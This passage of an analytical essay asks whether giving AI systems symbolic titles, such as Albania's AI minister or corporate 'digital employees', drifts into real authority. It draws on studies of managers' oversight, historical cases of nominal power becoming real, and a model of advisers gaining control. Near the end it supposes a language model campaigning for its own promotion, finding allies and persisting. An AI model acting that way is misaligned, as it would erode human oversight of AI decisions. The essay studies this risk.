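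How others describe an AI can matter too. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues showed American adults five-minute videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Of the 470 participants, those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models could have intentions or remember things. In a second study with 604 people, the machine video made participants less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. This suggests that a grand title could do some harm by replacing a plainer description that keeps people alert.

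*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested other labels in a study where 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A plain notice that they were talking to an AI did not change their perceptions of it. Stronger warnings, about the flattery or its effects, lowered their trust slightly (*d* between 0.11 and 0.18) but did not reduce the chatbot's influence on them.

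People's stated trust is a poor guide to their behaviour. The Iris group behaved as if they trusted the car more but didn't clearly say so. People who saw the warnings said they trusted the chatbot less, but it still influenced them. Experiments on AI titles therefore need to measure whether people check or obey the system, as well as what they think of it.

### Do managers check an "AI employee" less?

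The most relevant experiment so far is in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave managers in human resources and finance 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Everyone in the same field saw the same drafts. The researchers told one group that the drafts came from an AI tool, another that they came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee on the department's organisation chart, and the rest that they came from a human employee called Alex.

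The 813 managers in the final sample showed no significant average effect on any main outcome. Inattention is unlikely to explain this, because nearly nine in ten managers in the AI employee group remembered who had supposedly written the drafts.

The label did seem to matter to managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. The table shows how answers differed between managers who read about ALEX-3 and managers who read about a tool.

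| Outcome | Company lists no AI agents: tool group | Difference for AI employee | Company lists AI agents: tool group | Difference for AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 42% | +1.5 points | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for a second review, with a penalty for needless requests | 45% | −3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility given to themselves | 62% | +0.5 points | 51% | −9 points |
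| Responsibility given to the AI | 12% | +2 points | 19% | +8 points |

If the effect is real, a title can shift actual authority to an AI without anyone deciding to do so. A manager who catches 30% of the errors instead of 37% still signs every document but lets more of the AI's errors through. Managers at these companies were also a little more likely than others to say they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66% against 59%), so they might not notice the change.

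The subgroup is small, though. About 23% of the managers in the initial survey worked at companies that listed AI agents. If the share was similar in the experiment, each of the three groups had only about 60 such managers. The difference in blame between the two kinds of company was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than most researchers use.

It's also unclear whether the researchers chose this subgroup before they saw the results. They registered the experiment in advance, but the detailed analysis plan in the registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026), is private. The researchers balanced the groups by field and by how often managers reviewed work and used AI, but not by whether their companies listed AI agents.

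Companies that list AI agents also differ from others in many ways. They tend to be larger, and their managers in the survey were more junior. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI could explain the result, but none of these produced the same pattern. Some other difference, such as better experiences with AI at work, could still explain it.

The descriptions given to the two groups differed in more than the word "employee". Managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool and had used it to draft the documents themselves. Managers in the employee group read that ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and had done the drafting. It's reasonable to check a new tool more carefully than a system that has worked for half a year, and to feel more responsible for a document you drafted yourself. A cleaner test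 would give the tool and the employee the same history and change only the title.

More requests for a second review might be a good sign. Managers who had caught fewer than half the errors earned a reward for asking, and most groups caught about 40% on average, so asking was often the right choice. At companies that list AI agents, managers who read about ALEX-3 made the right choice more often than those who read about a tool. A second reviewer might have caught the errors they missed, but the company would have to pay for two people's time.

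Accounts of the study for a wider audience left out much of this uncertainty. A summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), an article by members of the team in *Harvard Business Review*, reports 18% fewer errors found without mentioning that this applied to a subgroup. Fortune (2026) reported that the practice was making human employees worse at their jobs. Krass was more careful, reporting in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for an MIT research group, that the overall differences were statistically insignificant.

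The most important result for the precursor claim received little attention. Wiles and colleagues asked the managers how much authority companies should give AI. In the tool group, 41% wanted AI to have at least some power to decide without a person stepping in. The AI employee label raised that share by about six percentage points, which could easily be chance. It had no significant additional effect at companies that list AI agents, and it didn't make managers more willing to spend money on AI instead of hiring people.

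Managers who thought a human had written the flawed drafts were 25 points more likely to favour giving AI this power. The researchers don't explain the difference, but these managers may have been more generous to AI because they hadn't just spent 20 minutes looking for its mistakes. If so, an AI's performance matters much more than its title.

### Obedience and blame

An AI minister or official is supposed to have power over others, whereas a manager who reviews an AI's drafts has power over the AI. The closest experiments on obedience involve robots, and their results conflict. According to the review of earlier work in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), people on a team with a human and a robot were more influenced by whichever had authority. Other studies found that people protested more when a robot, rather than a human, ran a tedious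 experiment, and were less likely to comply when a robot handed out punishments. Several found that making a robot more humanlike had no significant effect on compliance.

This suggests that a position of authority can matter more than a face or a voice. But a robot in the same room may be harder to ignore than software, so these results may not predict how a civil servant would treat an instruction from Diella.

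Giving an AI a place on the team can also increase the blame that people receive. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies comparing people who worked with an AI teammate with people who worked with another human. In one study, 602 participants judged wrongdoing in the processing of bank loans. When the harm was serious, they gave the human about 66 points of responsibility out of 100 if the teammate was an AI and about 51 if it was a person. The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that an AI has less autonomy.

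This is consistent with the results on ALEX-3, because the comparisons are different. People may blame an AI employee more than a tool but less than a human colleague. If blame depends on perceived autonomy, a title like "minister", which suggests independent judgement, could shift some blame from the people in charge to the machine.

The AI's role in a story can matter far more than such a shift. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) swapped the roles of a human and an AI, so that the one who had given instructions now carried them out. In one version, this hardly changed how much participants blamed the human. In another, it cut the AI's average blame from 74 to 26 out of 100 and raised the human's from 50 to 94.

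### Digital workers and what they can access

In July 2024 Lattice, which sells software for managing staff, announced that it would give AI "digital workers" official employee records. According to its chief executive's announcement, *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way* (Franklin, 2024), each digital worker would have training, goals, performance measures, "appropriate systems access" and a manager. A sample organisation chart listed an AI sales agent called Piper as an employee.

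Critics on LinkedIn and elsewhere quickly objected. One complained that the plan "disrespects the humanity of your real employees" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2024, *A $3 billion software unicorn scrapped its plan*). Three days after the announcement, Lattice said it would not pursue digital workers in its product further. Franklin later treated the episode as a misunderstanding, according to HR Brew's *Lattice CEO explains ‘big misunderstanding’ over AI rollout* (2024).

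The protest was against the title, and it stopped a personnel record but probably not much delegation. A company could still buy an AI sales agent and give it a password to the customer database, and the agent would have the same access with or without an entry in Lattice.

In 2025, Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) had given dozens of AI systems the name "digital employees" and their own logins, and it planned to give them email accounts, according to Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails*. Some cleaned up code and others validated payment instructions. By October 2025 the bank had more than 100, with human managers and performance reviews, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). Business Chief's *BNY CEO* later put the number at 140.

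One of them drafts replies to clients who ask what has happened to a payment. According to Microsoft, which has an interest in making the technology look good, the AI reads the client's email, judges how urgent it is, and pulls records from several of the bank's systems before writing the draft. A human manager then reviews it. This AI has access to far more than most AI board members seem to, but a person still decides what the client receives. The bank isn't known to have published how often managers change the drafts.

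A program that looks up payments needs a login whatever the bank calls it, so the name "digital employee" probably didn't cause the access. The name might have made access easier to arrange, because a bank already has procedures for giving a new employee an account, a manager and a list of permissions, and staff could adapt them for software. It could also improve oversight, since auditors can more easily tell what an AI did if it has its own login than if it uses its manager's.

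At consultancies, calling an AI agent part of the workforce can be little more than a way of counting. In January 2026 Bob Sternfels, the head of McKinsey, counted at least 20,000 AI agents in a workforce of about 60,000. That total doesn't measure access, because an agent that formats slides counts as much as one that can open a client's accounts.

The practice has spread despite Lattice's retreat. Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, and 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate. The managers all worked in human resources or finance in the private sector, and a research firm recruited them from its network of experts, so the share among all companies could be much lower.

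### What a public ceremony adds

A ceremony can affect people who never use the AI by showing them what others have seen. The political scientist Michael Chwe explained this in *Rational Ritual* (2001) through common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He argued that public rituals are good at producing this because each person in the crowd can see that the others are watching too.

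Common knowledge matters when people want to act only if others do. Suppose ten officials score tenders using an AI's rankings, which they recheck. Each would stop rechecking only if she expected at least six colleagues to stop too, because then nobody could single her out when a ranking was wrong. If their boss praises the AI to each official in private, each may think she's the only one who heard it, and they all keep checking. If the boss instead makes the AI an honorary colleague in front of all ten, each knows the others heard the same praise. They might all stop checking, even though none of them has learned anything new about the AI's accuracy.

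But the officials would also see one another's reactions, so if three of them laughed at the ceremony, everyone would know. Diella's noisy debut in Albania's parliament made it common knowledge both that the government had an AI minister and that the opposition rejected it.

The advisory seats in the United Arab Emirates are a better candidate for this effect. The promise of seats covered every federal board and drew no visible protest, so each director could assume the others were expected to welcome it. Nothing published shows whether directors thought this or whether it changed how they used AI.

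Chwe's argument applies much less to ordinary users. Someone who needs a birth certificate from Diella doesn't care whether the neighbours trust it too.

### The marriage ruling

A study of a US Supreme Court ruling gives some evidence that an official decision can change what people think others believe. In June 2015 the court ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry nationwide. For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the ruling. Afterwards, participants thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own opinions hardly changed.

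This was true of both liberals and conservatives, according to *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, a Behavioral Scientist article by a member of the research team. One explanation it offers is that people saw the court as a trustworthy institution that understood which way public opinion was moving.

The survey had no comparison group, because the ruling applied to the whole country at once. Tankard and Paluck also ran a controlled experiment before the ruling. When they presented a favourable decision as likely, both perceived norms and personal attitudes became more supportive. Institutions may therefore change people's own attitudes as well as their beliefs about what others think.

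The same ruling may also have hardened opinion in some places. In a later study described by the McGill Reporter, anti-gay bias fell about twice as fast after states legalised same-sex marriage themselves. In the 15 states that hadn't, bias rose soon after the Supreme Court imposed it. If titles for AI work similarly, an AI minister might make AI in government more acceptable where people already lean towards it and less acceptable where it seems forced on them.

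The two cases are very different. The marriage ruling gave people a legal right they could use the next day, so it was much more than a symbolic grant. Many Americans also knew gay couples who wanted to marry, while few Albanians know anyone who has had a tender scored by software.

Even so, a change in perceived norms could matter when people's own opinions stay the same. An official who privately distrusts an AI might still approve its rankings if she thinks everyone else accepts them. A survey that asks only "Do you approve?" could therefore miss the most important effect of a title.

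### When common things start to seem acceptable

Familiarity could change opinions more slowly. In *Normality: Part Descriptive, Part Prescriptive* (2017), Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe asked people about the average, ideal and normal amounts of various things, such as hours of television in a day. They reported that the "normal" amount tended to fall between the average and the ideal, so people's sense of what is normal seems to mix what others do with what they should do.

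If a practice becomes more common, people may therefore start to see it as normal even if their ideal stays the same. A manager might think no company should list software as staff, but find it less strange after hearing that a quarter of companies do. Bear and Knobe's comparison doesn't show how fast this happens, or whether people who find something normal will then vote for it.

One AI minister hardly changes what is common among nearly 200 governments, though heavy news coverage might make AI ministers seem more common than they are. Job titles for AI are more likely to change what seems common, because they're spreading among employers that people know. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, only about a third of managers in the tool group were comfortable with AI agents on an organisation chart. Managers were about nine points more comfortable if their own company already listed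 some. They may have got used to seeing AI agents listed, or companies may be more likely to list them when managers don't mind.

One experiment provides a hint that giving an AI a title can make people more accepting of such titles. Among managers whose companies listed no AI agents, reading about ALEX-3 raised the share who would be comfortable managing an AI employee from about 58% to 67%. The experiment measured many outcomes, so this increase could be due to chance. There was no statistically significant increase in these managers' comfort with seeing an AI on the organisation chart.

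### Could a poll detect the effect of an AI minister?

No known poll can show whether Diella's appointment changed what Albanians accept from AI. The most useful poll would have measured Albanians' support for giving AI a specific power, such as rejecting bids, before and after September 2025. A general question about AI in government could mislead because support can depend on the AI's role. In Britain and Japan, for example, people are more willing to let AI assist members of parliament than decide in their place.

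Albania has a large regular survey that could have included the question. The Institute for Democracy and Mediation's *Trust in Governance 2023* (2024) is based on interviews with a representative sample of 2,500 people in October and November 2023. Two polls of that size could usually detect a change of about four percentage points. But chatbots spread so quickly in those years that opinions might have changed that much without Diella.

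Pollsters could ask the same question in a neighbouring country and compare the two changes. With samples of this size, the changes would have to differ by nearly six points for the difference to be detected reliably. Kosovo is similar to Albania in many ways, but most people there speak Albanian and follow Albanian news, so they have heard of Diella too. A country less exposed to that news would also be less similar to Albania.

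The effect of a grant would be even harder to isolate in the UAE or Kazakhstan, because both governments were pursuing much larger digital programmes at the time, which could also have changed opinion.

According to Social Europe's *Albania’s AI Minister Cannot Fix What Citizens No Longer Trust*, the appointment felt like an empty gesture to many Albanians. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says many people abroad were proud of Diella, while the sense at home was that it had little to do with daily life. These commentators' impressions are plausible but can't measure a change in opinion.

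Even taking orders from an AI may not change people's political views on the technology. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv assigned more than 1,500 workers to either a human manager or an algorithmic "AI boss", according to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). Having an AI boss affected workers' satisfaction and performance, but weeks later it had not changed their views on AI in areas such as policing, welfare and education, whether their experience had been good or bad.

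Sceptical workers became more supportive of AI in government after reading about benefits such as greater consistency, while reading about risks such as racial bias reduced support. If this is also true of AI ministers, the arguments prompted by a title may affect opinion more than the title itself, in either direction. Polls taken before and after the title is granted would measure both effects together.

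Whether procurement decisions are really delegated to AI may depend more on the opinions of a few hundred officials than on the public's. Before the system opens, Albania could ask the officials who will sign Diella's rankings how often they plan to check them and how often they think their colleagues will. Once the system is running, it could compare their answers with how many planted errors they catch.

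## Have nominal powers become real before?

Nominal powers have become real before, usually after their holders spent years fighting for more power. The European Parliament began as an advisory assembly in 1952 and now shares the power to make most EU laws. Other promises, such as many of the rights in dictators' constitutions, went unenforced for decades. AI systems with titles have so far depended on people to seek more power for them, and few people have much reason to do so.

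### Why do organisations keep structures for show?

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, concluded that many organisations have departments, plans and procedures that have little to do with how the work gets done, often because outsiders expect them. A company with safety rules looks responsible to courts and insurers even if nobody enforces the rules. Economic forecasts can reassure investors "though no one may read, understand, or believe them". If a plan fails, its managers can point to the forecasts as proof that they were careful.

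Following such a structure literally can make the work harder. An official curriculum may not suit a particular class, so a good teacher will depart from it. A head teacher who inspected every lesson would either damage the teaching or create a record of teachers breaking the rules. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations avoid this through decoupling, a lasting gap between the official structure and what members do. People assume that their colleagues are competent and acting in good faith, and inspections become rare or superficial. Trustees and government agencies go along with this because accepting a certificate is easier than checking what it certifies.

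If this theory is right, a body that gives an AI a title for show will often praise the system but rarely evaluate it. The lack of published figures on how often officials follow such systems' advice fits the theory, but it could also be because the systems have given almost no advice.

AI ministers are also an awkward case for Meyer and Rowan's theory, which is about structures that people take for granted, like a personnel department. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations with unusual structures to have more trouble justifying themselves, and an AI minister is a very unusual structure. Using AI somewhere in government is much closer to what they had in mind, because a government that used none would now look backward.

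They made an argument and suggested research, but did not test their claims. Their account makes decoupling look very stable, but they also noted that people who publicly support the official structure tend to work harder behind the scenes to keep things running, and that some of them may come to want the structure to govern the work.

### How the gap closes

Sociologists call the closing of this gap recoupling. András Tilcsik described one case in *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), a study of a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency had adopted a formal budgeting system under outside pressure, but its older officials kept dividing the money informally. Even for show, the agency needed people who could do the calculations, so it hired staff with the right training. The new staff believed in the system, and as they gained influence and the older officials lost it, the agency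 began to budget the way it had long claimed to.

By giving the office a staff, the older officials had therefore made it harder to keep the title separate from real power. For AI, this suggests counting the people whose jobs depend on the title. Press officers who write an AI minister's speeches would gain little from letting it score bids, but twenty analysts hired to prepare its data might gain a lot.

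The comparison has a weakness because Tilcsik's recruits were campaigning for a method they would operate themselves. A clerk who sorts applications has little reason to push for software that sorts them without her. The engineers who maintain the software are more likely to resemble the recruits.

Recoupling can also happen against the wishes of most staff. For *The Myth Incarnate*, Hallett (2010) spent two years observing an urban elementary school in the United States. The school had officially accepted accountability, but teachers had kept a lot of freedom in their classrooms. When a new principal began to enforce accountability there, teachers described the result as "turmoil". The head of a procurement agency could similarly order officials to follow AI rankings they had ignored for years.

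Outside auditors compare what an organisation claims with what it does, so they can also push it to close any gap between the two. The organisation can do that by making the nominal power real or by withdrawing the claim. For example, if auditors asked the Albanian government for a list of tenders that Diella had supervised, the government could build the system faster or stop using the word "supervision".

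Career incentives may matter more than audits. Performance reviews for directors general in the United Arab Emirates cover how quickly they adopt AI, so they have a reason to push the technology even if they don't believe in it. But the reviews reward them for automating services, not for listening to the AI member of their board.

Two case studies can show how a gap between nominal and real power closes, but not how often this happens. Meyer and Rowan's theory gives some reason to think it's uncommon, because decoupling, the separation of formal structure from actual practice, is comfortable for nearly everyone involved.

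### An assembly that fought for power

In 1952, the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, gave its Common Assembly one serious power, which was to dismiss the Community's executive by a two-thirds vote. The assembly could otherwise do little more than debate. *Becoming Europe's Parliament*, a conference paper on the assembly's development, describes its role in law-making as consultative until the Single European Act of 1986.

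In 1962 the members of the European Communities' assembly decided to call it the European Parliament in all its languages. The governments kept writing "Assembly" in their official texts and didn't accept the new name in a treaty until 1986. The name was a symbolic grant that the assembly made to itself, and its members had already begun to campaign for the powers of a parliament when they adopted it.

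Members of the European assembly disagreed about whether to seek direct elections or more powers first, according to *The European Parliament, its powers, and the 1979 European elections* (Pittoors, 2024). In 1959 the German socialist Ernst Albrecht Metzger warned that an elected parliament with nothing to decide would discredit democracy. Fernand Dehousse, who chaired the working group on elections, expected elections to lead to more powers. The group recommended making the two demands separately, because governments might reject a combined proposal and leave the assembly with neither.

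In 1975 the Dutch socialist Schelto Patijn complained that opponents said Parliament could not be elected until it had power, and denied it power because it was not elected. Parliament overcame this circular objection in small steps.

| Year | Change | What the assembly could then do |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Common Assembly opens | Debate the executive's work and dismiss it |
| 1957 | Treaty of Rome | Give opinions on many proposed laws |
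| 1970 | First budget treaty | Influence a small part of the budget, about 3% at first |
| 1975 | Second budget treaty | Reject the whole budget |
| 1979 | First direct elections | Nothing new in law |
| 1980 | Isoglucose ruling | Delay laws by withholding its opinion |
| 1986 | Single European Act | Make some laws harder for governments to pass against its wishes |
| 1992 | Maastricht Treaty | Block laws in some fields under "co-decision" |
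| 2007 | Lisbon Treaty | Decide most laws on equal terms with the governments |

The 1979 European Parliament elections are the step that most resembles a ceremony, because they conferred prestige but no legal power. The Irish member Michael Yeats had predicted that direct election would "in itself change nothing" unless the new members worked at it. They did, and in December 1979, five months after they first met, they rejected the Community's budget for the following year. The 62% turnout had disappointed them, but Pittoors describes how they used it to argue for more power, claiming that voters would stay away from a parliament that couldn't do anything.

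#### The sweetener case

Parliament gained its power of delay from a dispute about isoglucose, a sweetener made from cereals. In March 1979 the European Commission proposed a new regulation for the isoglucose market. The Council, which represents the governments, had to ask for Parliament's opinion, but it adopted the regulation in June without receiving one. Roquette Frères, a French producer that objected to its quota, took the Council to court, and Parliament joined the case on the company's side.

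The European Court of Justice annulled the regulation in October 1980, ruling that the Council could not adopt such a law without Parliament's opinion (*Isoglucose case*, Penguin Companion to EU). The judges linked the duty to consult Parliament to the democratic principle that people should take part in power through a representative assembly. Vigano (2025), in *45 Years Since Roquette Frères v Council (C-138/79)*, calls the judgment a constitutional milestone.

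The company gained less. The Council consulted the new Parliament, reimposed the quotas retroactively, and won when producers challenged them again. The governments could still ignore Parliament's advice, but they now had to wait for it, which was a problem when a law was urgent. In 1981 Parliament changed its own rules so that it could postpone its opinion while it bargained with the Commission.

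The courts later limited these tactics. The legal commentary *Case C-65/93, European Parliament v Council of the European Union* describes a dispute over tariff preferences for developing countries. Parliament had agreed to treat the proposal as urgent but ended its session without debating it. The Council went ahead, and in 1995 the court sided with the Council because Parliament had failed to cooperate in good faith.

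Roquette Frères probably cared much more about its quota than about parliamentary democracy, and an AI adviser could gain influence through a similarly self-interested ally. Suppose a law requires an agency to consult an AI before awarding a contract, and officials fail to do so. A losing bidder might ask a court to annul the award. If the court did so, officials would consult the AI every time after that, even if they thought its advice was worthless. An AI whose role rests only on a press release could not gain influence this way, because officials would have broken no rule by ignoring it.

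#### Why did governments give in?

The members' persistence doesn't explain why national governments signed treaties that weakened their own control. Berthold Rittberger argues in *Building Europe's Parliament* (2005) that governments strengthened the European Parliament to repair a legitimacy problem they had created. When they moved a power to the European level, national parliaments lost control of it. In 1970, for example, the Community was about to receive its own revenue, so national parliaments would no longer vote on all of its money. The Single European Act later extended majority voting in the Council, so a national parliament could no longer stop a law by telling its minister to vote against it.

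On this account, decisions about money and voting rules created the opportunities, and the members' campaign helped them use those opportunities. Their earlier nominal status also mattered, because governments looking for democratic control already had a parliament they could turn to. *A matter of habit?*, an article on the sociology of Parliament's rise, treats giving Parliament more power as the EU's standard response to complaints about its lack of democracy. That looks like a precedent in the sense discussed earlier.

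Advisory bodies, even ones that resemble parliaments, can last for generations without gaining the power to decide. The Treaty of Rome also created the Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, and gave it a right to be consulted. It still only advises. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation, has had a parliamentary assembly since 1949, and that assembly has no power to make laws either.

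Members of the European Parliament could appeal to a principle that governments already accepted at home, that elected parliaments should make laws. Supporters of an AI minister have no equivalent principle, so they have to argue that it's faster, more accurate or less corrupt than people, as Rama did when he promised clean procurement. That claim may be easier to accept at first, but one rigged tender could discredit it, whereas the European Parliament kept gaining powers even as turnout fell in successive elections.

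Co-decision came 40 years after the first assembly. Parliament's power to dismiss the Commission took even longer to matter, and after 20 or even 40 years it would have seemed to have no practical effect. In 1999 the whole Commission resigned over a report on mismanagement, expecting Parliament to vote it out.

### The Soviet right to secede

The Soviet constitutions of 1924, 1936 and 1977 all gave the union republics, such as Ukraine and Lithuania, the right to leave. None of them included a procedure for leaving, and using the right was dangerous. In 1961 a Soviet court sentenced the Ukrainian lawyer Levko Lukianenko to death for helping to found a group that wanted Ukraine to secede by constitutional means. The authorities reduced the sentence to 15 years in prison.

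When the republics did leave, they mostly relied on other arguments. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990 on the ground that the Soviet Union had annexed it illegally in 1940. Invoking the right to secede would have meant admitting that it had joined lawfully. Moscow responded with an economic blockade and a law that set out the first procedure for using the right, which until then had existed only on paper. The procedure made secession difficult. It required the consent of two-thirds of all eligible voters and a transition of up to five years, and it gave the Soviet legislature the final decision.

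The Soviet government lost most of its ability to enforce that procedure when a coup by hardliners failed in August 1991. Ukraine declared independence days later. Lukianenko, by then a member of its parliament, helped write the declaration, which appealed to the United Nations Charter rather than the constitutional right he had gone to prison for using. Armenia organised a referendum under the new law, but declared independence two days after the vote instead of waiting for the transition to end.

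The institutions that came with a republic's status were probably more useful than the constitutional right to secede. Each union republic already had official borders, and a legislature and ministries that Moscow had controlled through the Communist Party. Because these bodies were already staffed, they were easy to put to new use once competitive elections in 1990 filled the legislatures with people who needed local votes. Valerie Bunce argued in *Subversive Institutions* (1999) that the federal structure of socialist states gave the leaders of republics the means to break up those states.

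All 15 Soviet union republics, which had the right to secede on paper, became recognised states. The autonomous republics inside Russia, which ranked lower and had no such right, did not, even though one of them, Tatarstan, had more than twice as many people as Estonia. The right itself may not explain the difference, because it went mainly to places that had a better chance of leaving anyway. Stalin had said in 1936 that a union republic should lie on the country's border so that it could in fact leave, and Tatarstan is surrounded by Russia. Similarly, if a government that was already keen on AI gives an AI system a title and later delegates real power to it, the title may not be the reason.

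### Promises that stayed on paper

Human rights treaties are a better test of how often promises come true, because researchers can compare nearly every country. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), by Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui, made this comparison for 1976 to 1999. It found that ratifying treaties often didn't make governments less repressive, and that repression sometimes got worse afterwards. A government could sign to improve its image, knowing that nobody would enforce the treaty. Yet countries with closer ties to international civil society did improve. The paper concluded that campaigners could use the growing legitimacy of human rights to pressure governments, even those that had signed in bad faith.

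Christopher Fariss's *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) challenged the evidence that governments behaved worse after signing human rights treaties. Monitors have become better informed and more demanding, so the same behaviour earned a worse score in the 1990s than it would have in the 1970s. A government can therefore appear to have got worse after signing when only the scoring had changed. His later work corrects for this and links ratification to better treatment, although it doesn't prove that signing caused the improvement. The case that treaties are empty is now weaker than it seemed in 2005. Counts of delegations to AI could be misleading in a similar way if journalists start to describe ordinary software as AI.

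National constitutions contain many broken promises as well. In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), David Law and Mila Versteeg compared the rights in constitutions with what governments did over about three decades. They reserved the word "sham" for constitutions that promise a lot and deliver little, so a harsh government whose constitution promises almost nothing doesn't have a sham constitution. The distinction is also useful for AI titles, since Ukraine promised only a spokesperson to read out what staff had written, while Albania promised a minister that would award every public tender.

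Adam Chilton and Versteeg reported in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016) that constitutional rights exercised through organisations, such as the right to form a union or a political party, were associated with greater respect for those rights in practice. Individual rights such as free speech generally weren't. They argue that a union has members, money and a strong interest in defending the right that lets it exist, while a person silenced by the police may be on her own. The European Parliament, with its hundreds of full-time politicians, is an extreme example of an organisation that can defend itself.

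The British Crown went in the opposite direction, losing its real authority while keeping much of its formal authority. A bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since Queen Anne in 1708. William IV dismissed his government in 1834, but the replacement he chose lasted only a few months because it couldn't win votes in the House of Commons. In 1867 Walter Bagehot wrote in *The English Constitution* that the monarch had the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn, which is close to an advisory seat.

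Ceremonial powers of this kind can still be revived. In 1975 Sir John Kerr, the Crown's representative in Australia, dismissed the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, using a power that many Australians had considered obsolete. He acted while the Senate was refusing to pass Whitlam's budget and the leader of the opposition was ready to take over. The opposition leader then won the election.

Whitlam's dismissal is a warning about powers that the law grants but everyone expects to go unused. Diella has a title but no such power. But if a law required an AI minister's electronic signature on every contract, purely as a formality, whoever controlled the software could one day withhold the signature.

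### Who would fight for an AI's power?

Politicians who sponsor an AI are the obvious people to push for making its powers real, but their interests are mixed. They get publicity from the announcement, long before any software has to work. Real delegation would also take decisions away from their own government, and a prime minister who lets a machine award contracts gives up a way to reward allies. Sponsors also leave office, as the sponsor of Romania's AI adviser, Ion, soon did.

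The officials who run the system have steadier reasons to want it to grow. More tasks mean a bigger budget, more colleagues and better careers, and civil servants often outlast prime ministers. In Albania these officials work at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, and in Kazakhstan they are the sovereign wealth fund's digital staff. In the UAE they include the AI teams that ministries must now set up, and those teams will contain many more potential advocates than the cabinet seat created.

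Vendors want to sell more software, but they don't all want it to have the final say. Their contracts are a better guide to what they will lobby for than their advertising. A company paid for each application it processes would like officials to stop slowing things down, but if it also had to pay for wrong decisions, it might insist on a human signature.

None of these people needs the AI to have a title. An official who wants software to reject incomplete bids, for example, can ask for that directly. Members of the European Parliament, by contrast, could gain power only through the Parliament.

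The systems haven't campaigned themselves. Diella's avatar defended its appointment in a speech to parliament, but the government had put it there and broadcast the speech. A language model could easily write a persuasive case for its own promotion. To do what the European members did, it would also have to remember its defeats, find allies and keep trying after its sponsor had lost interest. If people let AI office-holders do this, the historical comparison would be much closer.

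AI may also have a better chance of gaining real power than history suggests. Member governments guarded their law-making powers closely, so the European Parliament had to win them one treaty at a time. But officials may be glad to hand a tedious task to software, in which case no one has to fight for the handover.

### Missing histories

Nominal bodies that became powerful are easier to find than those that didn't, because few people write the history of an office that never gained power. Suppose governments create 200 nominal bodies and 10 eventually become powerful. If historians write about nine of those 10 and 19 of the other 190, a reader who finds all 28 histories will conclude that about a third of nominal bodies become powerful, when the true figure is 5%.

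This problem affects the studies of treaties and constitutions less, because they start from long lists of countries and include the ones where nothing happened. The European Parliament and Tilcsik's agency are much more useful for showing how a nominal power can become real than for estimating how likely that is.

Researchers could avoid this problem for AI by listing every title on the day it is granted and checking each one at fixed intervals. They would have to start soon, while the announcements are still online, and keep asking about systems like Ion long after journalists had stopped.

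## Can an AI adviser come to decide without being given new powers?

An AI adviser can come to decide many matters without gaining any legal power if it knows more than the people it advises, or if they stop checking its proposals. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that people often accept bad advice from AI, although professionals working in their own field can do much better. In the best-known cases of governments handing decisions to software, nobody had given the software a title first.

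### How advice turns into authority

Aghion and Tirole's mathematical model of the gap between the right to decide and actual control fits a board with an AI adviser fairly well. On any matter, the board has probability *E* of learning which option it prefers, and the adviser has probability *e* of learning which option it would recommend. If the board knows which option it prefers, it chooses that one, whatever the adviser proposes. If only the adviser knows, the board accepts the recommendation. If neither knows, the board does nothing, because a blind guess could be disastrous.

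The adviser therefore settles a matter when it is informed and the board isn't, which happens with probability

(1 − *E*)*e*

Suppose the members study 60% of matters well enough to reach their own view (*E* = 0.6), and the adviser, working from public summaries, can make a recommendation on half (*e* = 0.5). The adviser then settles 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, of matters. If the board gives the adviser all its papers, *e* rises to 0.9. The members begin to read less, and *E* falls to 0.5. The adviser now settles 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, of matters.

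| Situation | Board settles | Adviser settles | Nobody settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser sees public summaries (*E* = 0.6, *e* = 0.5) | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Adviser gets all the papers (*E* = 0.6, *e* = 0.9) | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Members also read less (*E* = 0.5, *e* = 0.9) | 50% | 45% | 5% |

The adviser's title is the same in every row. Most of the adviser's gain comes from matters that would otherwise have gone undecided, so the members might see the change as clearing a backlog rather than losing control.

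#### When is it sensible to follow the adviser?

Whether an uninformed board should accept an adviser's recommendation depends on the chance that they prefer the same option, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence (*α*). In their basic model, a recommendation that doesn't suit the board is no worse than doing nothing, so the board should accept any recommendation as long as *α* is above zero. They acknowledge in a footnote that the result depends on this assumption.

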